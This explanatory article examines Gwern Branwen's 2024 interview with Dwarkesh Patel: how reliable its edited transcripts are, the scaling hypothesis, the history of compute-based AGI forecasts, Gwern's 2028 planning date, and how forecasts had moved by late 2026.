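# Gwern Branwen's 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: AGI timeline, changes of mind and writing for AI

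## What was the interview, and how reliable is its text?

Gwern Branwen, usually just Gwern, is the pseudonym of an essayist who publishes long, heavily referenced pieces on artificial intelligence and many other subjects at gwern.net. In 2020, after OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-3, Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that ordinary neural networks would keep gaining abilities if they were made bigger. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews, often with people who work on AI, later introduced Gwern as one of the first people to see this coming.

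Patel interviewed Gwern in August 2024. They talked about AI, as well as libraries, Wikipedia and weight-loss drugs. Gwern offered 2028 as a date to plan around for artificial general intelligence (AGI), described coming late to the view that computing power drives progress, and urged people to write for future AI systems. AGI roughly means AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, but Gwern does not define it in the interview, and others define it differently.

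### How Patel and Gwern made it

Gwern's one condition was that Patel publish only text. They spoke in person for several hours during Gwern's visit to the San Francisco Bay Area. Gwern writes in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, an annotated copy of the transcript on gwern.net, that the two then rearranged some of the questions, cut padding and added links, leaving more than 15,000 words.

Patel wanted a video anyway, because people who watch podcasts apparently do not read transcripts. Several attempts with voice actors, computer graphics and synthetic speech failed, so he re-enacted the conversation with a friend, Chris Painter, and replaced Painter on screen with an avatar. Some viewers complained that the "AI voice" sounded robotic, but it was Painter's own voice.

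Patel released the episode on 13 November 2024, according to its Audible listing, *Gwern Branwen* (2024). The conversation took place about three months earlier, so when Gwern talks about what an AI might do in three years, the period runs from August 2024 to August 2027. Clips of the episode circulated on Twitter again in mid-2026, and anyone who counted from then would get 2029 instead.

The editing matters more. Gwern helped prepare the transcript, so it is good evidence of what he was willing to put his name to, but much weaker evidence of how he spoke. He and Patel moved questions around, so the order of two answers on the page doesn't show that one led to the other in the conversation. They also cut padding, which removed most of the hesitation, though one "Ehmm…" remains just before the remark about 2028. Outsiders can't check the text against the original conversation because the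 only public recording is of two people performing the text.

Even an accurate transcript can contain mistaken memories, and much of what Branwen says about AI is recollection, some of it going back to the mid-2000s. The 2020 essay provides a partial check, because it shows that he did not invent at least one part of the story for the interview. In it, he had already admitted to early scepticism about computing power, and had mocked the opposing view with nearly the same "build it and they will come" phrase that appears in the interview.

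### Two transcripts, and some headings

Patel published a transcript of the interview in *Gwern*, the episode's page on his site, and Gwern has an annotated copy on gwern.net. These two published texts agree almost everywhere, but Gwern has continued to add to his copy, mostly in square brackets.

Some of these brackets only clarify a reference, but others add new opinions. In the interview, Patel asks why AI systems still struggle to act as independent software engineers. Gwern answers that nobody trains them for it, because developers use as little reinforcement learning (training by reward) as they can. Directly below this answer, the annotated copy adds a bracket that begins "Since this interview, labs have started real RL training". A careless reader could think Gwern said in August 2024 that this shift was already under way, when his answer was close to the opposite. Another bracket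 opens with "An example I'd give now", and in a third he explains how reading old journals about an earlier generation of AI helped him recognise that scaling was different. A reader might want to cite the third as evidence of how he reached his views, but it is not in Patel's text.

Gwern's copy also contains changes that brackets don't mark. Patel's transcript has AI-run firms making "myopic choices", while Gwern's copy has myopic "justifiable" choices, and "tree search" has become "Monte Carlo tree search". These changes are trivial, but they show that the text outside the brackets is not fixed either. Patel's transcript has a bracketed insertion too. Asked what question he would put to the writer Jorge Luis Borges, Gwern says he doesn't want to give a bad answer, and a polished question follows in brackets.

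Quotations should therefore come from Patel's transcript, and nothing in brackets in either version counts as Gwern's view in 2024.

The transcript's section headings need the same caution. "What to do in remaining 3 years until AGI" is an editorial label, though it reads like a flat prediction. Gwern's answer beneath it is conditional: he describes how to choose projects "if you take seriously the idea of getting AGI in a few years". Patel also builds assumptions into his questions, such as that Gwern now knows AGI is coming. Gwern mostly answers the practical part without challenging these assumptions, which is a weaker commitment than asserting them himself.

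### Language models and the scaling hypothesis

A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-3 or Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict text. During training, a computer shows the network some text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and slightly adjusts its many numerical parameters to reduce the error. The first and largest stage of training, which uses a huge body of text, is called pretraining.

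The 2020 essay explains how predicting the next letter can produce something clever by looking at the error in bits per character (roughly, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle the next letter). Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned that "e" is common, "z" is rare and a space comes every five characters or so gets down to about 5. Learning words and punctuation brings the error to 3 or 4, though the output is still gibberish. Learning which words tend to appear together takes it below 3. At around 2 the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a sample can pass for human writing for a few sentences. People playing the same guessing game reach about 0.7.

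At that stage, the model still differs from the person by making many kinds of rare mistakes, such as having a dead character speak or ice cream melt in the freezer. Each adds very little to the average prediction error. Even getting "he" and "she" right every time, instead of guessing, reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. But the easier improvements have run out by then, so the model can only predict better by learning whatever lies behind the text, including some reasoning.

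Branwen concedes in the same essay that this argument had never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. It shows that a model with a low enough error would have to be intelligent, but not that any real network, trained on a realistic amount of text, would reach that error. The network might be too small, or might use all its capacity to memorise facts.

That gap needed evidence, and GPT-3 supplied some. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and its error went on falling along the curve that researchers had fitted to smaller models:

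error ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computing used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives an error of about 1.73. This error is per word or word-piece, so it can't be compared directly with the bits per character above. A thousand times more computing would give about 1.24. The gains are slow but steady, and someone can calculate them before spending the money. The formula doesn't show which abilities will come with a given error, and Gwern writes in the essay that he isn't aware of anyone who knows.

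The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks gain general abilities mainly from more computing power, data and parameters. Gwern distinguishes two versions. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they only need to train larger networks for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all that data. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed in 2020 to the AI company DeepMind, size matters a great deal, but researchers must still invent the right parts one at a time, much as if they were copying a brain module by module.

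Post-training is everything done after pretraining to shape how a model behaves. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system acts, something scores the result, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. In the interview, Gwern borrows an image from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw data is the cake and RL is the cherry on top. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, reports that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training. Post-training still needs a pretrained model to work on, as the image suggests, but the image now understates how much it contributes.

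### The compute-first argument

In the interview, Gwern names three people who had been right about this before him: Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. To forecast human-level AI, all three estimated how much computing the brain does and extended the trend in hardware prices to find when that much would become cheap. They expected workable algorithms to appear at about that time.

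The brain estimate sounds like the hopeless step, but Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, found a neat way into it. The retina is a piece of nerve tissue whose job is fairly well understood. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

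100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which implies 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that power. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec called that plausible but had no independent measurement of it, so the check is weak.

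Moravec then plotted how much computing power $1,000 could buy from 1900 onwards. After the Second World War the amount doubled every two years, and by the late 1990s it was doubling about every year. If that trend continued, brain-scale machines would be cheap in the 2020s.

The predicted date depends only weakly on the estimate of the brain's computing power. When prices fall exponentially, an error of a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by only ten doublings, or ten to twenty years at the rates Moravec had observed. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls estimating the brain's power at 1 trillion operations per second in the 1970s, 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. His expected date hardly moved from 2020 or 2030 with the last increase, because hardware prices had meanwhile started to fall faster.

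Kurzweil used a different method in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10^16, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Yet Kurzweil expected that much computing for $1,000 by about 2023, no later than Moravec did, partly because he assumed that future machines would do brain-like calculations at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary ones. The agreement between their dates in the 2020s is therefore weaker support than it looks, because their estimates were quite different and this extra assumption helped bring the dates together.

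The third step, from hardware to algorithms, is the one that can really fail. Moravec defended it with history. He wrote that from 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second, and the field stalled. After 1990 their power doubled every year, and machines began to read text and recognise speech. Programs for reading print show how faster hardware might lead to better algorithms. On slower computers, people had to build the detectors for parts of letters by hand, while machines about ten times faster could learn unusual typefaces from examples. As Moravec later put it, the growing computer would be "a platform to evolve the algorithms". His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs instead. The history favours Moravec, but it can't settle the matter, because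 researchers were also accumulating ideas during those thirty years.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange that followed the paper. He asked whose computer was supposed to determine the rate of progress. If it is the typical researcher's, then anyone wanting faster progress should dismiss most of the researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. If it is the biggest machine available to anyone in AI, the date should depend on what a rich sponsor will pay for, and the $1,000 computer is irrelevant. This is a good objection. Moravec had assumed that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when real ones were so plentiful. But elsewhere in the same paper he described big computers at a factory doing the training once and copying the results into great numbers of cheap robots, which would justify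 paying for the big computer. This is also much closer to what happened with GPT-3. By the estimate in Gwern's essay, OpenAI spent around $5 million on training it, and then let many people use the one model.

In the interview, Gwern summarizes the older argument as saying that enough computing power could lead to the discovery of a network design to match the brain, and that AI was more or less futile until then. This is a fair summary of Moravec, but Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design. His 2008 Scientific American article for general readers, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, predicts the hardware for around 2020 but doesn't expect the software to be largely mastered until 2029.

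Legg was even further from "build it and they will come". In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the single most likely year for human-level AGI. He wrote that computing power would probably stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More computing power would help by making the search more powerful and letting clumsier algorithms succeed, but someone would still have to do the searching, and Legg was looking to neuroscience and machine learning for clues. When Gwern described DeepMind's weak version of the scaling hypothesis in 2020, he used Legg's phrase about a more powerful tool for hunting algorithms. So when Gwern says in 2024 that Legg, Moravec and Kurzweil were right, he is crediting them with seeing that computing power came first. The strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that a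 simple design only has to be scaled up, goes well beyond what Legg or Kurzweil had written.

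## When did Gwern expect AGI, and why 2028?

Gwern told Patel that he thought 2028 was a sensible year to plan around for AGI, and he credited the date to Anthropic. He never said when he himself expected AGI to arrive. The year came up only after Patel asked whether an AI could write Gwern's essays.

### The exchange

Patel had asked how Gwern meant to spend the next few years, given that AGI was coming. Gwern answered that he did some things simply because he wanted to, whether or not an AI could do them "in like 3 years", which doesn't imply that he believed such an AI would exist. After listing three tests for choosing projects, he made the most definite forecast in the exchange, which was about ordinary projects. He complained that many of the things people work on now will give them two or three years of use at best before an AI could have done the same job.

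Patel asked Gwern whether two to three years was his timeline for an AI that could write a Gwern-quality essay. Gwern hesitated and didn't give a yes or no. He said he had ideas about how to make it possible, and that it might not take AGI if the system could draw on everything he had written, because many of his potential essays were already mostly in that writing.

An AI that assembles an essay from Gwern's notes still depends on the years he spent making them, though the assembling may be the difficult part. Later in the interview, Gwern describes collecting oddities for a long time without realising that they are connected, until one day he sees the link and writes the whole essay in one go. An AI given only the oddities would have to find the link itself. It is hard to know how much intelligence that takes, so the answer tells us little about his timeline.

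Gwern then turned to "AGI in general" and said that "the Anthropic timeline of 2028 seems like a good personal planning starting point".

Gwern's 2028 date is hard to score as a prediction because he attached no probability to it and didn't say what would count as AGI or how far either side of 2028 it might come. Elsewhere he says that his expected date had been moving earlier by about two years per year since the early 2010s, but not what it was by 2024. Right after naming 2028, he talks about "the next 3 years", although the end of 2028 was more than four years away. This vagueness matters little, though, to someone deciding which projects to put off.

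Forecasters usually summarise a timeline by its median, the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The single most likely year, or mode, is often earlier, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take decades. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people, led to confusion between the two. Seven months after publishing it, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A planning date can differ from both the median and the mode because it also depends on the consequences of being wrong, so two people with identical beliefs can reasonably choose different dates.

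### Describe it now, do it later

Gwern argues that people lose little by planning around 2028. Someone with a project in mind can write down what they want, why it would be good and how to do it, and leave the work to a later AI. If the AI doesn't come, they can still do it themselves.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a project takes 200 hours to do and 10 hours to describe. Its owner puts the chance of a capable AI by 2028 at 30%, and would give up 20 hours of their time to avoid the delay. Doing the project now costs 200 hours. Describing it and waiting costs, on average,

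10 + 20 + (0.7 × 200) = 170 hours,

because there is a 70% chance that they end up doing the work anyway. Waiting is better by 30 hours. More generally, it is better whenever

chance of a capable AI > (hours to describe + cost of delay) ÷ hours to do.

Here the right-hand side is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. So someone who sees only a 20% chance that the AI will come by 2028 should still plan around 2028 for this project. Readers therefore can't infer Gwern's median from the remark.

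The same calculation shows when the advice fails. If the work is urgent, and the delay is as bad as losing 100 hours instead of 20, the chance has to exceed 55% to justify waiting. At 30% the owner should start now. If doing the project would teach its owner something worth 120 hours, an AI that does the job saves them only 80 hours on balance, and the chance has to exceed 30 ÷ 80, about 38%. If the learning is worth more than the 200 hours, as with exercises set to teach a student, waiting is never worthwhile, even if the AI is certain to arrive.

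"You can always go back" is also a better argument for postponing one project than for postponing twenty. Someone who has put off four years of work, and finds in 2029 that AGI hasn't arrived, will have many projects described but no more time to do them than before. Gwern's answer is that you probably weren't going to do many projects in those years anyway. That seems fair for a writer's wish list but much less so for a doctoral thesis.

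Some projects, including some of Gwern's, also can't be described in advance. He recalls that his essay on evolution as a backstop for learning began as an argument about why corporations don't evolve, then grew to include neural networks and finally pain as he read more, so a description written at the start would have been of a different essay.

The plan doesn't need AGI, though, only an AI that can do the particular project. The chance to use in the formula is therefore at least as high as the chance of AGI, and far higher for some kinds of work.

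### Anthropic's date

Gwern doesn't name a person or document as the source of "the Anthropic timeline". The obvious candidate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had been on Patel's podcast in 2023. A reader commenting on Benjamin Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled Amodei saying on the podcast that something very like AGI was two to three years away, which would mean 2025 or 2026. The reader complained that Amodei was still saying two to three years in 2025.

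A critic's paraphrase is weak evidence, and it doesn't support a date of 2028. Neither does a January 2025 news report, cited by Kokotajlo and colleagues, that Amodei thought AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. That report also came out five months after Gwern spoke. Gwern may have used "the Anthropic timeline" as shorthand for what he thought people at the company expected. If so, the year he chose was a little more cautious than the dates attributed to Amodei, its chief executive.

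### Legg's forecasts

In the interview, Gwern discusses Shane Legg's forecasts but does not credit the 2028 date to him. Readers could easily credit it to Legg by mistake, because he had been giving much the same date for over a decade.

Legg's December 2009 post, which made 2025 the single most likely year for human-level AGI, also gave a range. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a sceptical blog post written in reply, reports the forecast as about 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. In December 2011 Legg left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. A log-normal distribution is a lopsided hump with a long tail on the late side, and the tail pulls the mean (the average date, weighted by probability) beyond the mode. The median lies between the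 two, and it follows from them. Counting in years from 2011, the mode is 14 and the mean is 17, so

median = (14 × 17 × 17)^(1/3) ≈ 16,

or about 2027. Around the same time Legg answered a questionnaire that asked when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave 2018, 2028 and 2050. The middle figure agrees with the 2011 forecast to within a year or so. The last is much later than the 2036 in the original post, so Legg was steadier about the centre of the forecast than about how late AGI might be.

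In the October 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel read Legg his 2011 forecast and asked how he had arrived at it. Legg traced it to reading Kurzweil in about 2001. He reasoned that if computing power and data both kept growing exponentially, people would have more and more reason to find algorithms that could use them. He also expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that this would eventually unlock AGI. He still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and predicted that in 2029 someone would tell him he was wrong regardless. By AGI he meant a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do. A machine would pass his test if people searched hard for such a task at which it fell short and found none.

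Legg later called that bar "minimal AGI". The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, reports that he expects "full AGI" three to six years after the minimal kind. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, up to inventing new scientific theories. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, a profile that dates this interview to December 2025, praises his sixteen years of consistency. His date has not changed, but anyone who remembers only "Legg, 2028" may well imagine full AGI, which he expects in the 2030s.

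Gwern recalled to Patel that Legg had been giving "very precise predictions", with the first generalist system around 2019, human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. The 2019 date clearly comes from the 2011 post, where Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly learned for itself. The other two dates seem to come from a single forecast that Gwern remembered as two. Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AGI itself, not for a weaker kind of agent, and 2030 could be his mean of 2028, rounded up. Gwern may also have mixed in other material, such as the scenario for the early 2020s with which Legg ended a talk at Halloween 2009. Wood (2009) described that talk in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, and there is a copy on gwern.net.

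An 18-year interval isn't very precise, either. Gwern's version is tidier than the original and makes Legg look better at predicting the intermediate steps than his posts justify. In the annotated copy, Gwern puts an opening quotation mark before it, as though the words were Legg's, but Patel's transcript has none.

### Why agents were weak in 2024

For AGI to arrive around 2028, AI had to get much better at acting on its own, which it did badly in August 2024. Patel gave a software engineer's working day as an example, and Gwern replied that labs hardly trained models to act.

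Gwern said that the web pages a model learns from contain what people produced, such as a finished program, and occasionally a description of how they made it. They don't contain the step-by-step records of situation, action, result and reward that reinforcement learning uses. He found it miraculous that models trained this way could act at all. He pointed to DeepMind's Gato as an example of training agents directly.

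If Gwern was right, agents should have improved quickly once labs started training them properly. Labs have since started, and agents have improved, though Gwern wrote in a later note that RL is one of the most expensive ways to learn anything. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes a case close to the one Patel had in mind. Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. Someone who had followed Gwern's advice in 2024 and written a description of that job instead of starting it would have done very well.

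The timing fits Gwern's diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because other things also changed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts RL as one of four drivers that all kept working, along with pretraining, giving models longer to think, and the software that turns a model into an agent.

That software can make a large difference. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal themselves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both runs used the same model, so extra training can't explain the gap. Legg had made a related point to Patel in 2023, when he said that language models lacked anything like episodic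 memory, the human ability to learn a specific thing quickly and recall it the next day. He expected a change of architecture to fix this. So Gwern had found a real cause of the models' weakness, and probably a large one, but some of the weakness lay outside the training.

### 2028 in December 2026

When Gwern named 2028 it was an early date. Several well-placed people now expect something at least as dramatic by then, or sooner.

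The sharpest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

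Their forecasts had been gradually moving earlier for months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The jump in November followed an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

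That is unusually direct evidence, but it concerns only one company. METR also would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted these would change the broad conclusion. An AI that replaces AI researchers could still fall short of AGI in Legg's sense, even if only for a while.

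Legg has moved his forecast earlier too. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports that he provisionally puts the chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2027 at 65%. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI later. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects it in two to three years, so late 2028 at the earliest. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI was already here, but as AGI Society points out, neither defined it. Gwern hadn't defined it either, so nobody can say whether his 2028 forecast now looks early or late.

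A panel polled in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave much later dates. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) said 2047. But these dates are for a much harder milestone, and they assume it is reached this century. The AI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI is slow to master could delay the milestone for years after Legg's minimal AGI had arrived.

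Recent results also give some reason to discount the panel. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Things the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd is hardly a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and 18 months is a short time to test forecasts about 2047. But even if the panel is right about the distant milestone, that would matter for Gwern's purpose only if it implied that the chance of an AI able to do an ordinary project by 2028 is below about 15%. For much software work, AI can already do such projects.

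## Did Gwern change his mind about AI too slowly?

Gwern told Patel that he had been wrong about AI for years, but he never said that he had been slow to correct himself. Readers infer this from his story, in which the evidence kept supporting the same view and he kept moving a little closer to it. The inference is fairly reasonable for the last few years before GPT-3, but much weaker for the 2000s, when there was little evidence to respond to.

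### From "ludicrous" to GPT-3

When Gwern read Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s, he thought it "ludicrous" that a supercomputer as powerful as a brain would somehow make the right algorithm appear. He saw algorithms as difficult mathematics that required deep insight, which he thought nobody could get by buying computers.

He began to doubt this after DanNet and AlexNet, two image-recognition networks of the early 2010s that ran on graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games. Cheap chips might have come first and better algorithms followed, as Legg and the others had predicted, or this might have been an isolated success. Branwen recalls that he kept reading. Datasets and networks grew, researchers went from one consumer GPU to two and then eight, and every day someone applied the same kind of network to a new problem. He says there was "no real eureka moment" and compares the experience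 to drops of water hitting him every few days.

Language models changed his mind more suddenly. GPT-2 could summarise a text when prompted, which made Gwern wonder whether Moravec was right after all. He treated GPT-3 as the "crucial test" because it was one of the biggest jumps in scale anyone had tried and wasn't limited to a narrow task such as playing Go. He expected the paper to be dull if scaling didn't work. The first or second page had a chart of how well the model learned new tasks from a few examples, and after seeing it he decided that Legg, Moravec and Kurzweil had been right.

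Gwern says he made a "basic error" in ranking algorithms above computing power. He now thinks computing power has to come first, because researchers find good algorithms by trying many versions, most of which fail over some small detail. Someone with only enough computing power for a few attempts gives up before reaching the version that works. He says that ResNets, a network design that transformed the field in 2015, were published in 1988 and worked then, but at such a small scale that everyone forgot them. He doesn't dismiss algorithms, though. His *May 2020 News* (2020), the newsletter in which his GPT-3 essay first appeared, mentions research showing that better methods had cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 since 2012.

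He partly blames scientific papers for the error. Researchers tell a neat story about how they reached an idea and leave out the trial and error, so a reader whose own results came from luck assumes that other researchers got theirs by thinking. This seems a good explanation of why someone who learned about AI mainly by reading would overrate insight.

When Patel asked whether he had ever updated too far, Gwern said he had thought so a few times. He thinks people got carried away after DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at Go. When big reinforcement learning projects, such as OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, then failed to solve hard problems outside games, he started to think "maybe we kinda overshot there". The GPT models removed that doubt by supplying the unsupervised learning that Yann LeCun had compared to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top.

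### Two years per year

Patel also asked how Gwern's timeline had changed over 20 years. Gwern said that from roughly 2005 to 2010 he put AGI "somewhere well past like 2050", though near enough that he might live to see it. After DanNet and AlexNet, his estimate dropped by about two years per year, "every year until now".

That could mean either of two things. If the expected date moves two years earlier each year, someone who said 2052 in 2012 would say

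2052 − (2 × 12) = 2028

in 2024. But if the number of years remaining shrinks by two each year, the 40 years remaining in 2012 become 40 − 24 = 16, and the date in 2024 is 2040. The years remaining shrink by one each year even for someone who never changes their mind, so this is a much smaller change.

The moving date is the more natural reading, but it gives 2028 only if we start from 2052, and Gwern said "well past" 2050. Starting from 2060, the same rate gives 2036, and the date would have to move earlier by nearly three years each year to reach 2028. So this remark can't establish that he expected AGI in 2028.

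On either reading, such a steady fall looks like a fault. A good forecaster's estimate already takes account of what they might learn next. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E).

A forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, also applies to an average arrival date, so a forecaster who expects to keep moving the date earlier should move it now. Suppose someone says 2052, but thinks there is a 90% chance that next year's news will make them say 2050 and a 10% chance that it will make them say 2054. The weighted average is 2050.4, so they should say that now.

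The pattern in Gwern's numbers would have been hard to miss. If a forecast starts at 2052 in 2012 and moves two years earlier each year, the 40-year gap shrinks by three years annually and closes after about 13 years, in 2025. A forecaster who noticed this in 2015 should at least have asked why they were still saying 2046.

But a steady fall can also be perfectly rational. Suppose instead that the unlucky 10% is the chance that deep learning hits a wall, which would push the date back to 2070. Then the average is

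(0.9 × 2050) + (0.1 × 2070) = 2052,

and 2052 is the right thing to say. This forecaster will still move earlier nine years out of ten. If the odds stay the same, the chance of doing so 12 years in a row is 0.9^12, or about 28%. For someone whose moves were equally likely to go either way, it would be 1 in 4,096.

How much this run of changes counts against Gwern therefore depends on what he expected each year, which we don't know. His account fits the rational case quite well, since he says that deep learning kept reaching barriers and then getting past them. But it is a single run that he recalled afterwards, and he probably remembers it as smoother than it was. For example, if his doubts after Dota moved his AGI date later, then the date didn't get earlier every year.

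### What he wrote at the time

Dated forecasts would settle much of this question, but Gwern cites none of his own in the interview, and none of the earlier writings discussed here gives a year or a probability that he assigned to AGI before 2019. He did take an interest in other people's forecasts. *AI timeline predictions*, an analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong, checked whether 65 predictions of human-level AI fell within the forecaster's lifetime, and Gwern suggested assuming that everyone lives to 80.

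The most useful early text is Gwern's *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his newsletter about 2019 that someone reposted on a wiki. It supports the interview on the main point, that he had followed deep learning since AlexNet and "gradually" became convinced through years of reading papers.

The draft also supports the later bracket about old AI journals in the annotated transcript. When Gwern read them in about 2009, he admired the software on 1980s machines but rolled his eyes at the AI they produced. With deep learning, GPUs were a nightmare to program but the results were "uncannily good". So he didn't invent this comparison after the interview.

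The draft shows no sign of the doubts about AlphaGo and RL. Gwern lists AlphaGo among the things that strengthened his belief, and marvels at how quickly it went from a distant prospect to unbeatable. He may have had the doubts and got over them by then, but the only evidence for them is what he said in 2024.

He was also less sure in the draft that he had made a mistake, though by 2024 he was calling it an error. In the draft he asks why he and everyone else had ignored neural networks, and adds, "Were we wrong, or just unlucky?" He was still asking in a 2020 online discussion of GPT-3. He wrote that deep learning had been easy to predict, even down to roughly the right dates, but only for people who accepted what had looked like a lunatic fringe theory. He wondered whether everyone else had been wrong for good reasons, like the Greeks who rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the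 Sun.

GPT-3 also seems to have changed Gwern's mind less than the phrase "crucial test" suggests. In *2019 News*, his published summary of that year, he was already close to the strong scaling hypothesis. He wrote that it looked more and more as though AGI could come from training a huge number of simple units on a wide variety of tasks, without hand-built modules.

Yet GPT-3 did surprise Gwern. He admits in the 2020 essay that he had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, and that results from several other large language models had made him think the gains were starting to tail off. This is consistent with believing that scaling would eventually produce AGI, since he could believe that and still expect the next step to disappoint. By May 2020 he already took scaling seriously. He had changed his mind sometime between 2012 and 2019, and there are no dated forecasts from that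 period to check.

### The predictions of 2022

If Gwern were habitually slow to change his mind, we would expect him to have kept underestimating AI after he accepted the scaling hypothesis. His *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, makes a long list of predictions for the next two years. He later added notes to many of them, some in 2025. He also links to a third-party evaluation from 4 October 2024 but doesn't report its results, so the grades here are his own.

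He expected someone to eventually build a music generator, and the companies Suno and Udio did. He predicted that neural networks would replace older methods for analysing ordinary tables of data, and grades this "largely true". As a wildcard, he suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement. It has since improved enormously, though mostly after the two years were up.

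Gwern says his most important mistake was about how companies would use their models. He thought the large firms would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access, and would instead use the models behind the scenes for jobs like ranking search results. Then ChatGPT became enormously popular, and the firms panicked and released their own. He says he doesn't feel bad about being wrong, because nobody expected this, even inside OpenAI.

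That excuse is fair for ChatGPT, but he had made a similar mistake before. In 2020, Branwen thought GPT-3 was unlikely to make many organisations change their research philosophy, much less start an arms race. By 2022, he reported that Google's two AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, were both prioritising scaling. So he twice underestimated how fast companies would act on a success. This is the closest his dated writing comes to a consistent error, and it has little to do with how fast the technology itself improves.

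Gwern's wrong predictions about the technology were mostly too optimistic. He expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by doctored images, but he later noted that nobody had shown this and researchers had dropped the question. He thought models would naturally be able to keep learning while in use. He still considers this well supported, but developers weren't doing it. He also hoped for a larger successor to DeepMind's Gato that could control robots, write code and fill in web forms, though he warned that it might not appear. It didn't, because after ChatGPT came out, Google merged its two AI labs and told DeepMind to concentrate on a competing language model.

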